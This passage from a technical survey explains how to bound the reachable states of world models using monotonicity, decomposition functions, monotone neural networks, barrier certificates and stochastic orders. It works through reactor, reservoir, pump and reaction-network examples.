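meets all three conditions. Careless limits make it loose. In the reactor, the effect of coolant on temperature is $-1$, so $m_{12} = 1$ gives the tight function. With $m_{12} = 2$, the width of the temperature range grows at the rate $3\delta_2$ instead of $\delta_2$, and the long-run growth rate of the box rises from 0.30 to 0.79.

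*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations* (Abate and Coogan, 2020) shows how to merge several decomposition functions into one. The merged function uses the largest of their rates for each lower face of the box and the smallest for each upper face. The resulting box lies inside the intersection of the boxes that the functions give separately.

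Yang and Ozay had already shown that a decomposition function always exists for discrete-time models. Their function gives the smallest possible box after one step, but not after several.

### How boxes grow

Even a tight decomposition function need not give the smallest box around the states that the model can reach. For the plane rotation $\dot{x} = -y$, $\dot{y} = x$, the widths of the computed box satisfy $\dot{\delta}_1 = \delta_2$ and $\dot{\delta}_2 = \delta_1$, so the sides of an initially square box grow as $e^t$. After one full turn, at $t = 2\pi$, they are about 535 times as long, although the true set of states has rotated back to where it started.

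The box grows because each moment's box includes corners that no trajectory has reached, and the next moment's box has to cover where those corners would go. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) illustrates it with Moore's classical example, a small square that rotates about the origin. Enclosing the square in a new upright box after every eighth of a turn multiplies the width by $\sqrt{2}$ each time, or by $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ over a full turn. The width grows more when the square is enclosed more often. With a new box at every degree, the full-turn factor is about 480. The limit is 535, which is the factor for the doubled model because it is in effect enclosing the square at every instant.

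Splitting the initial square into smaller squares helps, but slowly. Bringing the final width of each piece back to the original width would require 535 pieces along each side, or about 287,000 in all. The experiments in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* also need increasingly many boxes over time to cover the rotated square to a fixed accuracy.

Abate and colleagues also offer a way to gauge how loose a bound is. They use a decomposition function for the time-reversed model to compute an inner box. The model can reach every state in this box, provided the box's lower corner stays below its upper corner. For the rotation, the inner box shrinks as $e^{-t}$. After a quarter turn, the true reachable set from a unit square is again an upright unit square, but the outer box is 4.8 wide and the inner box is 0.21 wide. If the inner box crosses a safety limit, the model can violate that limit, but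 if only the outer box crosses it, the model may or may not be able to violate it.

The reactor shows that a model can settle down while its box grows without limit. Its widths obey

$$\dot{\delta} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}\delta,$$

whose growth rates solve $\lambda^2 + 3\lambda - 1 = 0$ and are about $+0.30$ and $-3.30$. The reactor's own rates are $-0.38$ and $-2.62$.

Discrete-time models behave in the same way. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies models $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + b$ that converge because the spectral radius of $A$ is below 1. Each step multiplies the vector of interval widths by $|A|$, the matrix of absolute values, whose spectral radius can exceed 1. If each step turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, the widths grow by a factor of $0.9\sqrt{2} \approx 1.27$ per step.

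This matters for world models made from neural networks. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a non-decreasing function $\sigma$ to each entry. With $W = W^+ - W^-$, where both parts are non-negative, the layer's output is at most

$$\sigma(W^+\overline{x} - W^-\underline{x} + b),$$

and swapping $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ gives the lower bound. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* uses the term inclusion function for such a pair of bounds. Each layer's bounds can be exact while the bounds for the whole network are loose. Suppose the first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, with $b$ large enough to keep every unit in the linear range of $\sigma$, and the second layer takes half their sum and half their difference and removes the effect of $b$. The network returns its input unchanged, but bounding it layer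 by layer doubles the width of a square box. Ten steps of this model, which never moves, would widen the box 1,024-fold. Multiplying the two matrices together before taking bounds removes the problem here, but in general that works only where $\sigma$ is linear over the whole box.

### Choosing coordinates for a tighter box

The widths depend on the signs and sizes of individual links, so changing variables can change the widths. The reactor is much easier to bound in the coordinates $p$ and $q$ along its eigenvectors, where the range of $p$ shrinks as $e^{-0.38t}$ and that of $q$ as $e^{-2.62t}$.

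However, the initial box is not a box in these coordinates. If the temperature and the flow both start between 0 and 1, the smallest box in $p$ and $q$ that contains every start is $-0.45 \le p \le 1.17$ and $-0.17 \le q \le 0.45$. The temperature is $p + q$, so its upper bound is $1.17e^{-0.38t} + 0.45e^{-2.62t}$. By comparison, the previous section's wider cone gives the exact maximum temperature, which is reached from the start $(1, 0)$.

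| Time (minutes) | Highest temperature above target | Bound from original coordinates | Bound from eigenvector coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 12.3 | 0.026 |

The original coordinates give the smaller bound for just over half a minute, after which the eigenvector coordinates do. Both bounds are valid throughout, so a safety case can use whichever is smaller at each moment.

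Good coordinates can also give a useful bound where no cone exists. Let the coolant flow decay at a rate $d$ below 2, so that the temperature spirals in towards its target. With $\omega = \sqrt{1 - d^2/4}$, $y_1 = \omega x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2 - (d/2)x_1$, the model becomes

$$\dot{y}_1 = -\tfrac{d}{2}y_1 - \omega y_2, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = \omega y_1 - \tfrac{d}{2}y_2,$$

a rotation with equal damping in both directions. The box in these coordinates grows at the rate $\omega - d/2$, which is negative if $d > \sqrt{2}$. At $d = 1.8$ it shrinks at a rate of 0.46, although the box in the original coordinates grows at a rate of 0.45.

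For a pure rotation, no fixed linear coordinates can do better than $e^t$. In any such coordinates the matrix has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & -a \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a^2 + bc = -1,$$

because its eigenvalues remain $i$ and $-i$. The product $bc$ is negative, so the widths grow at the rate $\sqrt{a^2 + |bc|} = \sqrt{1 + 2a^2}$, which is at least 1. Coordinates that turn with the model would stop the growth, but a nonlinear model may turn at different speeds in different places.

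Abate and Coogan test changes of coordinates on nonlinear models. A box in the new coordinates is a parallelogram in the old ones, or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Their first model is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 + 1,$$

with a disturbance $w$ between 0 and $1/4$ and a small parallelogram of starting states. They bound the states that it can reach at time 1 in ten coordinate systems and intersect the results. The intersection has an area of 1.71, against 0.67 for the true set, so even ten coordinate systems leave it about two and a half times too large.

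In another example, $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 - x_2 + x_2^3 + w$ and $\dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The variables $y_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$ turn this into

$$\dot{y}_1 = y_2^3 + w, \qquad \dot{y}_2 = y_1,$$

which is monotone for the componentwise order. The resulting parallelogram is the smallest of its shape that contains every reachable state. Even so, intersecting it with a second parallelogram, from coordinates in which the model is not monotone, removes more of the unreachable states. The true set is not a parallelogram, so no single one can fit it. Finding an order that the model preserves is therefore no reason to stop looking at other coordinates.

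The shape of the starting set matters too. Abate and Coogan divide a hexagon of starting states into three parallelograms, bound each in its own coordinates and take the union of the results. Each piece needs its own run, and a safety limit has to hold for all of them.

### Monotone parts joined by negative feedback

Two copies can also tighten the bounds obtained by cutting links, where the cut signals become inputs to a monotone model. Enciso and colleagues study models of the form $\dot{x} = f(x, g(x))$. Here $f$ is monotone in the state for some K-order and increases with its input, while the feedback signal $g(x)$ falls as the state rises. They double the model as

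$$\dot{\underline{x}} = f(\underline{x}, g(\overline{x})), \qquad \dot{\overline{x}} = f(\overline{x}, g(\underline{x})).$$

The upper copy receives weaker suppression than the lower copy. $K$ can be any cone with non-empty interior, so the bounds need not be boxes, and a cone found by the previous section's methods can still be useful when it fits only part of a model.

This arrangement can support conclusions about all future time. Suppose that $a \preceq b$, that the lower copy moves up from $a$ when the upper copy is at $b$, and that the upper copy moves down from $b$ when the lower one is at $a$:

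$$f(b, g(a)) \preceq 0 \preceq f(a, g(b)).$$

Then no trajectory that starts between $a$ and $b$ leaves that region. The two copies move towards each other and converge to states $a^*$ and $b^*$, and in the long run every such trajectory lies between these. If $a^* = b^*$, every such trajectory converges to that state.

The testosterone model, with all its constants equal to 1, shows how using both bounds improves on using one. Cutting its one negative link gave an upper bound that settles at 1 for every variable. Since $x_3$ is therefore at most 1 in the long run, the first variable's production rate, $1/(1 + x_3)$, is at least $1/2$, and $1/2$ is a long-run lower bound for every variable. That lower bound limits production to $2/3$, which becomes the new upper bound and raises the lower bound to $3/5$. Repeating these steps gives upper bounds $1, 2/3, 5/8, \dots$ and lower bounds $1/2,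 3/5, 8/13, \dots$, which both converge to the true steady state, about 0.618.

Each round applies the map $k(u) = 1/(1 + u)$, which gives the feedback signal once the cut model has settled under a constant input $u$. Enciso and colleagues prove that such a model converges if $k$ has no period-two points, meaning no two different values that $k$ maps to each other. The equation $k(k(u)) = u$ reduces to $u^2 + u - 1 = 0$, which has only one positive solution, so $k$ has no such pair. They also give a quicker test, which requires the slope of the feedback to be below 1 in size. This model narrowly fails it because the slope at zero has size exactly 1.

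With stronger feedback, the bounds can stop tightening before they meet. If the production rate is instead $3/(1 + x_3^2)$, two different values $u$ and $v$ map to each other when $u(1 + v^2) = 3$ and $v(1 + u^2) = 3$. Subtracting gives $(u - v)(1 - uv) = 0$. Since $u$ and $v$ differ, $uv = 1$ and $u + v = 3$, so the values are about 0.38 and 2.62. The two copies settle at these values, although the model has a stable steady state at about 1.21.

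Part of this gap is useful when the feedback is delayed. Enciso and colleagues show that their results still hold with a delay, and that the resting values of the two copies do not depend on its length. In the example, the feedback has a slope of about $-1.19$ at the steady state, so with a delay of $\tau$, a small deviation proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$ satisfies $(1 + \lambda)^3 = -1.19e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The steady state becomes unstable once $\tau$ exceeds about 6. The range from 0.38 to 2.62 also holds for these delays, so a designer can rely on it without knowing the delay.

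Angeli and Sontag describe an earlier small-gain theorem as the main result of *Monotone Control Systems*. It covers two monotone parts that feed each other. The whole model converges if each part settles to a single steady state under every constant input, repeatedly passing a signal round the loop converges to one value from any start, and the directions of the responses meet suitable conditions. Enciso and colleagues require only that each constant input have one steady state, without assuming that the cut model approaches it.

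These tests are easiest when there are few cuts. With one cut signal, $k$ is a function of one number, so plotting it is enough to look for period-two points. Cutting the EGFR map as DasGupta and colleagues did would give a $k$ with 137 inputs and outputs.

Sometimes the second copy is unnecessary. Rapaport, Laraj and El Khattabi (2024), in *Comparison of solutions for non-monotone dynamical systems*, give conditions under which a model that fails the sign test still keeps the componentwise order for some pairs of starting states. In the reactor with $d = 3$, the starts $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are such a pair. Their difference lies in the cone between the model's two eigenvectors, and the model preserves this cone. Both eigenvectors have positive entries, so the hotter start remains hotter, with more coolant flowing, at every later time. In general, the order preserved under the paper's conditions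 need not come from a cone.

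## Checking order preservation in learned and random world models

The tests so far start from the model's equations. Engineers who fit a neural network to data can constrain it to preserve a chosen order, or train it freely and check its derivatives afterwards. Either way, the result applies to the network, which may differ from the system that produced the data. If the model is random, they must also define when one probability distribution is above another.

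### Building the order in

If every weight in a network layer $\sigma(Wx + b)$ is non-negative and its activation $\sigma$ never decreases, raising an input cannot lower any output. Stacking such layers keeps this property because, by the chain rule, the network's Jacobian is a product of non-negative matrices. A step-by-step world model built this way is monotone for the componentwise order, whatever non-negative values the weights take after training.

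The same network $N$ can be adapted to preserve other orders. For an orthant order, the model can flip the signs of the downward coordinates before applying $N$ and flip them back afterwards. If a cone $Hx \ge 0$ has as many faces as the space has dimensions, $H^{-1}N(Hx)$ preserves its order. With more faces, $H$ has no inverse, so this construction fails. A continuous-time model can use $\dot{x} = N(x) - \alpha x$, because in continuous time a variable's effect on itself may have either sign.

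Non-negative weights restrict what the network can represent. The activation $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is convex, meaning that its slope never falls, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) points out that non-negative weights make the whole network convex too. Such a network cannot learn that the flow out of a road levels off at the road's capacity, although that response is monotone. Bounded activations can level off, but *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) warns that a poor choice of initial weights can then make the training signal vanish. Another remedy is to mix ReLU with $\min(z, 0)$, which is concave and never decreases. The network can then represent the flow out of a road with capacity 1 as $\min(x, 1) = 1 + \min(x - 1, 0)$.

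*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists several other designs. One uses interpolated look-up tables with inequality constraints on their entries, and companies have deployed it in ranking systems. Another is a recurrent network with constrained weights, which a credit bureau has patented for credit-risk indicators. Recurrent networks matter for world models because they carry a hidden memory from step to step. The partial order must therefore include this memory, and a bounding state's memory must be at least as high in the order as the memory of every state it bounds.

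A softer option is to penalize derivatives with the wrong sign during training. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) offers both a constrained architecture and a penalty, and leaves inputs with unknown effects unconstrained. A single unconstrained influence can break the order that a safety bound on the whole state relies on. A penalty also doesn't guarantee the correct signs at states where it wasn't evaluated, so a network trained this way still has to be checked.

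### Checking the derivatives afterwards

Suppose a network has learned that the depth $x$ of an upper reservoir, between 0 and 2 metres, adds

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1.5)$$

to the next depth of a lower one. Water spills over at 1 metre, and above 1.5 metres a bypass diverts half of any further increase. The slope is 0, then 2, then 1, so $g$ never decreases even though one of its weights is negative.

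Interval methods bound the slope without tracing every state. Over the whole range, each of the two ReLU units may be on or off, and treating them separately gives a slope between $-1$ and 2, which doesn't rule out a negative slope. A slope of $-1$ would require the second unit to be on and the first off, which never happens. Splitting the range at 1 metre shows that the slope is never negative. Below 1 metre both units are off and the slope is 0, and above it the first unit is on and the slope is between 1 and 2.

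Mixed-integer methods avoid the false alarm by giving each unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Linear inequalities tie these variables to the state: the second unit can be on only if $x \ge 1.5$, and the first can be off only if $x \le 1$. A solver then finds the true minimum slope, 0. However, $N$ undecided units allow up to $2^N$ combinations, and a model with $n$ variables has $n^2$ derivatives to check. For a polyhedral cone, the quantity to minimize is $h \cdot Jv$ for every face $h$ and edge $v$. This is linear in the entries of the Jacobian $J$, so both methods still work.

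With smooth activations, one can instead evaluate each derivative at finitely many points. If a derivative is at least 0.1 at a point and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance (measured by the largest change in any coordinate), it stays non-negative within 0.1 of that point. Covering an $n$-dimensional unit cube this way takes $5^n$ points, or almost 10 million in ten dimensions. Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela also express partial monotonicity (monotonicity in some of the inputs) as a positivity condition, and their LipVor method certifies it for trained networks.

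All these checks apply only to the region they cover. If we add a third unit, $-3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2.2)$, to the reservoir network, it outputs zero everywhere between 0 and 2 metres, so it affects neither the fit to data from that range nor the check there. Above 2.2 metres, it makes the network's slope $-2$.

Trajectories therefore have to stay in the region where the signs were checked. If that region is a box, the corner test from the section on other cones is enough to show that the model's trajectories stay inside. The model must move up from the lowest corner and down from the highest, even under the worst inputs. The real system can still leave the box if the model is wrong.

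### What data can and cannot show

A network built to preserve the order passes all of these tests, whether or not the real system preserves it. Suppose a reactor's excess temperature $x_1$ and extra coolant $x_2$ determine its next excess temperature, $0.5x_1 - 0.3x_2$. In all the recorded data, the controller kept $x_2$ equal to $x_1$, so the next excess temperature was always $0.2x_1$. A monotone network can learn $0.2x_1$ and fit every record perfectly. With the bounding state $(1, 1)$, it certifies a next excess temperature of at most 0.2 for every state below. But the state $(1, -1)$, a hot reactor with less coolant than normal, is below $(1, 1)$, and its actual next excess temperature is 0.8.

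Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, argue that a model with built-in physical properties will probably generalize better, even if it fits the training data slightly worse. This is plausible when the real system has those properties. The reactor data could not show whether it did, so the engineer's knowledge of what coolant does has to come from another source.

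A single new experiment would have exposed the error. The state $(1, -1)$ is below $(1, 1)$, but its next temperature is higher, 0.8 against 0.2. One ordered pair that loses its order refutes monotonicity for that order, provided that the inputs were ordered too. If each reading may be off by up to $e$, the recorded starting states must be at least $2e$ apart in the right direction in every coordinate, and a later reversal counts only if it exceeds $2e$. A log may contain no reversal because it contains few comparable pairs, which are scarce when there are many variables.

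Unrecorded disturbances raise the bar further. Let a change of size $r$ in the state change the next state by at most $L_x r$, let $L_w$ play the same role for disturbances, and let no two disturbances differ by more than $D_w$. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* shows that two trajectories from the same start then differ after $t$ steps by at most

$$L_w D_w\,(1 + L_x + \dots + L_x^{t-1})$$

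in any coordinate. If the system is monotone for each fixed disturbance, a trajectory that starts lower can therefore overtake one that starts higher by at most this amount, and only a larger reversal refutes the property. With $L_w D_w = 0.1$ and $L_x = 0.9$, the allowance never exceeds 1. With $L_x = 1.1$, it reaches 5.7 after 20 steps, so the early steps make the better test.

No finite set of observations proves monotonicity without further assumptions. The map $x + 0.01\sin(200x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its slope ranges from $-1$ to 3. If the true map strictly preserves a cone, a model with small enough errors in its derivatives also preserves it, but an accurate fit doesn't ensure that those errors are small.

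A known bound on the derivatives limits how far the order can fail between tested points. Suppose the model preserves the order for every ordered pair of points on a grid with spacing $\delta$, and the next state changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Rounding two ordered states down to the grid keeps them in order and moves each successor by at most $L\delta$, so the order can fail by at most $2L\delta$ in a single step. Proving that it never fails requires something like a bound on how fast the derivatives change, and derivatives that are bounded away from zero. Both approaches need a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

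### Barrier certificates for unknown monotone systems

If physical knowledge justifies the assumption, even a small amount of data can be very useful. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state with thresholds $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$. It is at most $\gamma$ at every initial state and at least $\eta$ at every unsafe state, and any state with $B \le \delta$ moves to another with $B \le \delta$. No trajectory from an initial state can therefore become unsafe. A neural network can represent $B$, but someone has to verify these conditions at infinitely many states.

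*Neural Barrier Certificates for Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) brought monotonicity to this problem. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) described a framework that needs neither an explicit model nor Lipschitz bounds. The 2026 paper by Alavi and colleagues gives the fullest account. It assumes that the system $f$ is monotone for the componentwise order and that a simulator of $f$ is available to query, and it makes $B$ monotone too.

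Divide the states into boxes. For a box with lowest corner $a$ and highest corner $b$, it is enough to check that

$$B(a) \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; B(f(b)) \le \delta.$$

To see why, take any $x$ in the box with $B(x) \le \delta$. Since $a \le x$, $B(a) \le \delta$, so the check gives $B(f(b)) \le \delta$. Since $f(x) \le f(b)$, it follows that $B(f(x)) \le \delta$. Checking the two corners $a$ and $b$ is therefore enough for the whole box. Disturbances are included using the corners of their own boxes.

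Alavi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe set is upper-closed, meaning that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe, then a system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists. The search can therefore be restricted to monotone certificates without missing any safe system. In their proof, $B$ is low on every reachable state and every state below a reachable one, and high elsewhere. If the system is safe, $B$ is high on every unsafe state, because any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe.

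On monotone Lotka–Volterra population models, the monotone method needed 9 samples and 5.2 seconds for two variables, and 107 samples and 10.1 seconds for 100. For two variables, a competing method that refines its certificate with counterexamples took 47.5 seconds, and one that relies on Lipschitz bounds took 85.9 seconds and a million samples. Neither competing method converged within 12 hours for three variables. The monotone method also found safe controllers for a network of 13,659 oscillators in about 13 minutes, and certified a motorway model with 1,000 sections in 9 minutes from 151,001 samples.

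The competing methods don't use monotonicity, so these figures mostly show how much assuming it helps. The choice of network also mattered. Alavi and colleagues' design takes the maximum of several non-decreasing functions of the state, passes it through a network with non-negative weights, and takes the minimum over several such branches. It produced certificates in 62 seconds for a 2,000-variable population model and 9 minutes for the motorway. Neither an ordinary network with non-negative weights nor an older min-max design, each with the same or nearly the same number of parameters, produced any in 12 hours.

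Certification can also require many samples. For a motorway model with only two variables, four boxes were not enough to certify safety in single steps, and the successful run used 103,000. The 1,000-section motorway relied on a version of the condition with a 50,000-step lookahead.

If there is no controller to design, the comparison result may certify safety with less computation. The simulator starts from a bounding state $y$ and runs with the highest disturbances. If the trajectory is back below $y$ after $k$ steps, monotonicity implies that every later state is below one of the first $k$. If those $k$ states are safe and the unsafe set is upper-closed, $k$ queries prove safety for all time in any number of dimensions. A different certificate is more useful when no such bounding state is known.

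Alavi and colleagues do not test whether the system is monotone. In the multi-step versions of their condition, the algorithm already simulates from both corners of each box, so comparing the two results would show whether their order was preserved, with almost no extra computation. A reversal would void the certificate.

### Order between probability distributions

In a random world model, each state leads to a probability distribution over next states. In *Stochastic Monotonicity and Realizable Monotonicity*, Fill and Machida compare such distributions on a finite set of states using the standard stochastic order, in which $P$ is below $Q$ if $P(U) \le Q(U)$ for every upper-closed set $U$. A Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and chance, is stochastically monotone if a higher state always has a higher next-state distribution in this order.

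Order preservation in a random model requires more than a higher average. Suppose a network predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 from a lower state, and mean 1 and standard deviation 3 from a higher one. The chance of ending above $-2$ is 98% from the lower state but only 84% from the higher one, so the order fails, because the higher state must be at least as likely to end above every threshold. Many learned models predict a spread that depends on the state, so a monotone mean doesn't guarantee that they preserve order.

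The check is also larger than a sign test. On a 10-by-10 grid with the componentwise order, it covers 180 pairs of neighbouring states and 184,756 upper-closed sets.

A bound on expected harm requires stochastic monotonicity. A harm function that never falls along the order is a constant plus positive multiples of indicators of upper-closed sets, so its expected value is no smaller under the higher distribution. The expected harm one step ahead therefore also never falls along the order, and by induction the same holds for any number of steps. Summing over time bounds the expected total harm.

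To bound a property of a whole random path, such as its peak, we need another result, which Fill and Machida credit to Strassen. If $P$ is below $Q$, we can draw one state from each distribution so that the state from $P$ is always at or below the state from $Q$. Starting from $x \preceq y$, we draw the two next states this way and repeat from each new pair. The path from $x$ then stays at or below the path from $y$, so the probability that harm ever exceeds $c$ is no higher from $x$ than from $y$.

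Estimating that probability takes many runs, though all can start from $y$. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of an overflow is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent runs with no overflow.

### When no order-preserving random map exists

Many simulators draw a random seed that fixes the next state from every current state at once. If the resulting map preserves the order for every seed, the chain is realizably monotone. Realizable monotonicity implies stochastic monotonicity, but Fill and Machida show that the converse is false.

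Their counterexample, which Ross found independently, has four states. Picture two pumps, A and B, with "none failed" at the bottom, "both failed" at the top, and the two single failures incomparable in between. From each state, the chain moves to one of two states with equal probability:

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| None failed | None failed, or A failed |
| A failed | None failed, or both failed |
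| B failed | A failed, or B failed |
| Both failed | A failed, or both failed |

The chain is stochastically monotone, though it is not a realistic model of a pump. Even so, no seeded simulator of it can preserve the order. Suppose one did. On half of the draws, "none failed" leads to "A failed". On those draws, "A failed" and "both failed" must lead to "both failed", and "B failed" must lead to "A failed". On the other half, "B failed" leads to "B failed", so "both failed" must again lead to "both failed". "Both failed" would then always lead to itself, which contradicts the last row.

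We can also calculate a lower bound on how often any simulator must break the order. Consider three events: "none failed" leads to "A failed", "B failed" leads to "B failed", and "both failed" leads to "A failed". Each has probability 1/2, so on average 1.5 of them occur per draw. At most one can occur in a draw that preserves the order, and at most three in a draw that breaks it. If the order breaks with probability $q$, then $1.5 \le (1 - q) + 3q$, so $q \ge 1/4$. In at least a quarter of the draws, some ordered pair loses its order, however the simulator uses its seeds.

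The order can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each state and a line between each state and those immediately above it. Fill and Machida prove that every stochastically monotone chain is realizably monotone exactly when these lines form no closed loop. A loop needs at least four states, so no smaller counterexample exists. Stochastically monotone chains on a single scale are always realizably monotone, because one can draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and move to the point below which a fraction $u$ of the next-state distribution lies.

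The componentwise order gives no such guarantee once there are two variables, because $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ already form a loop. A particular chain may still be realizable, and Fill and Machida give a linear programme that decides whether it is. However, the programme needs a variable for each joint outcome, which means 256 variables for four states and 10 billion for ten. It is easier to build the property in by training a network that takes the state and a random number as inputs and is monotone in the state for each value of the random number.

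None of this weakens the bounds on expected harm or on peaks for a single system, because those bounds need only stochastic monotonicity. It matters when several systems share the same randomness. Suppose the same weather drives 100 reservoirs, all starting below a bounding state, and a reservoir started at that state would have a 0.1% chance of overflowing. If every possible weather acts as an order-preserving map, then whenever any of the 100 overflows, a reservoir started at the bounding state would overflow too, so the chance that any of them overflows is at most 0.1%. With stochastic monotonicity alone, we can only add up the separate chances, which gives a bound of 10%.

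Randomness also changes what counts as a refutation. A simulator might toss a coin to choose between two levels, and reverse the meaning of heads when it starts from the higher level. Runs with the same seed would then always end at different levels, half the time in the wrong order, even though both starts give the same distribution of outcomes and the chain is stochastically monotone. Refuting stochastic monotonicity requires comparing how often runs from two ordered starts reach an upper-closed set chosen in advance. With 1,000 independent runs from each start, each observed frequency is within 0.05 of the true probability at least 98.6% of the time. If the frequency from the lower start exceeds the frequency from the higher start by more than 0.1, the data refute the property with at least 97% confidence.

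## Matching the order to the harm being bounded

Bounding harm requires the harm function to be monotone in the order that the world model preserves. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* argues that monotonicity is less restrictive than it looks, because the componentwise order is only one of many that a model might preserve. But the danger usually determines the harm function in advance, and that function may not be monotone in an order that the dynamics preserve.

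### The gradient condition

A smooth harm function $h$ on a convex region respects the K-order exactly when its gradient $\nabla h(x)$ lies in the dual cone $K^*$ at every state $x$ in the region.

To see that the condition suffices, take $x \preceq y$ and let $v = y - x$, which is in $K$. Adding up the changes in harm along the line from $x$ to $y$ gives

$$h(y) - h(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla h(x + sv) \cdot v \, ds.$$

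Each gradient is in $K^*$, so the integrand is never negative and $h(x) \le h(y)$. Conversely, if $\nabla h(x) \cdot v < 0$ for some state $x$ inside the region and some $v$ in $K$, a short step from $x$ along $v$ moves up in the order but lowers the harm. *Order-Preserving Functions* (Marshall, Walkup and Wets, 1967) gives necessary and sufficient conditions of this kind for cone orders in general.

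As with the sign test, the region has to be convex, or at least order-convex. Suppose a machine operates at speeds $x$ from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, with harm $x$ in the lower range and $x - 5$ in the upper one. The slope is 1 in both ranges, but harm falls from 1 at speed 1 to $-2$ at speed 3.

For a polyhedral cone $K$, the check at each state is finite. Jafarpour and Coogan note that passing to the dual cone swaps faces and edges. So we can either check that the gradient has a non-negative inner product with every edge of $K$, or write the gradient as a non-negative combination of the vectors perpendicular to the faces of $K$.

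For the reaction of A and B to form C, the order found earlier has a cone with edges "more A", "more B" and the reaction itself, $(-1, -1, 1)$. If the harm is $p_A a + p_B b + p_C c$, the edges give the conditions

$$p_A \ge 0, \qquad p_B \ge 0, \qquad p_C \ge p_A + p_B.$$

This order can bound the toxicity of the mixture only if a unit of C is at least as toxic as the units of A and B that formed it. If only A is toxic, the order can't bound the toxicity, because the reaction moves the state up while removing A. An order that ignores C and ranks states with more A and less B as higher suits that harm. The model also preserves this order if the reaction never runs backwards, because A and B use each other up.

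### What a larger cone costs

A larger $K$ makes more pairs of states comparable but has a smaller dual, so fewer harm functions qualify. In the plane, the angles of a wedge and its dual add up to 180 degrees.

A family of cones described by Sootla and Mauroy (2015), in *Operator-Theoretic Characterization of Eventually Monotone Systems*, shows the whole range of this trade-off in one model. For the two strains of algae that suppress each other, it consists of the cones

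$$K_\alpha = \{v : \sqrt{\alpha}\,|v_1 + v_2| \le v_1 - v_2\}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

The sum $v_1 + v_2$ shrinks as $e^{-3t}$ and the difference $v_1 - v_2$ shrinks more slowly, as $e^{-t}$, so the inequality continues to hold for every value of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the cone is the orthant "first up, second down". The table gives the harms of the form $x_1 + \kappa x_2$ that each cone can bound, where $\kappa$ is the weight of the second strain.

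| $\alpha$ | Angle of the wedge | Directions that are comparable | Weights $\kappa$ it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11° | 6% | up to 0.82 |
| 1 | 90° | 50% | up to 0 |
| 0.01 | 169° | 94% | from $-1.22$ to $-0.82$ |

Raising $\alpha$ further makes the wedge as narrow as we like, though it remains a proper cone. The same construction works for any diagonalizable linear model that strictly preserves some proper cone, so every such model also preserves proper cones under which almost no two states are comparable. Every model is monotone for the zero cone. The claim that a world model is "monotone for some cone" is therefore trivially true unless we also require the cone to be large enough, for example by listing starting states that have to lie below the bounding state.

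### Ranking every state by one number

As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, $K_\alpha$ widens towards the half-space $v_1 \ge v_2$. Any half-space $\{v : c \cdot v \ge 0\}$ ranks states by a single number, the coarse variable $z = c \cdot x$, so any two states are comparable. But the dual of the half-space is a single ray, so the order can bound a harm only if the harm depends on $z$ alone and never falls as $z$ rises.

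A continuous-time model preserves this order exactly when the coarse variable $z$ evolves on its own, meaning that its future depends only on its present value. If the model preserves the order, two states with equal $z$ are each below the other and must remain so. Their values of $z$ therefore agree at every later time, so $z$ evolves on its own. Conversely, if $z$ follows a smooth equation $\dot{z} = g(z)$, two different solutions cannot cross, because solutions that meet are the same solution. A larger $z$ therefore stays larger, and the model preserves the order.

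In discrete time, the map from $z$ to its next value must also be non-decreasing. For example, if the map sends $z$ to $-z$, the next value depends only on $z$, but the order reverses at every step.

Chemists call such a reduction exact lumping. In *Lumping of reaction networks*, Eilertsen, Romanovski and colleagues (2026) prove a test that goes back to Li and Rabitz. At every state, the Jacobian must map any change that leaves the coarse variables fixed to a change that also leaves them fixed. For a single coarse variable, this means $c^{\mathsf{T}}J(x) = \lambda(x)\,c^{\mathsf{T}}$ for some number $\lambda(x)$. Jafarpour and Coogan's condition $HJ = PH$ reduces to the same equation when $H$ has only the row $c^{\mathsf{T}}$.

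If the coarse variable is the total of all the variables, the test requires every column of the Jacobian to have the same sum. For the algae both columns sum to $-3$, so the total's rate of change depends only on the total. A model of early infections in two cities, with travel between them, can fail the test. Travel only moves cases, so the column sums are the cities' growth rates. If these are 10% and 20% a day, 100 cases lead to 10 or 20 new ones on the first day, depending on which city they are in. The model then doesn't preserve the ranking by total cases, although it does preserve the componentwise order, which can still bound the total.

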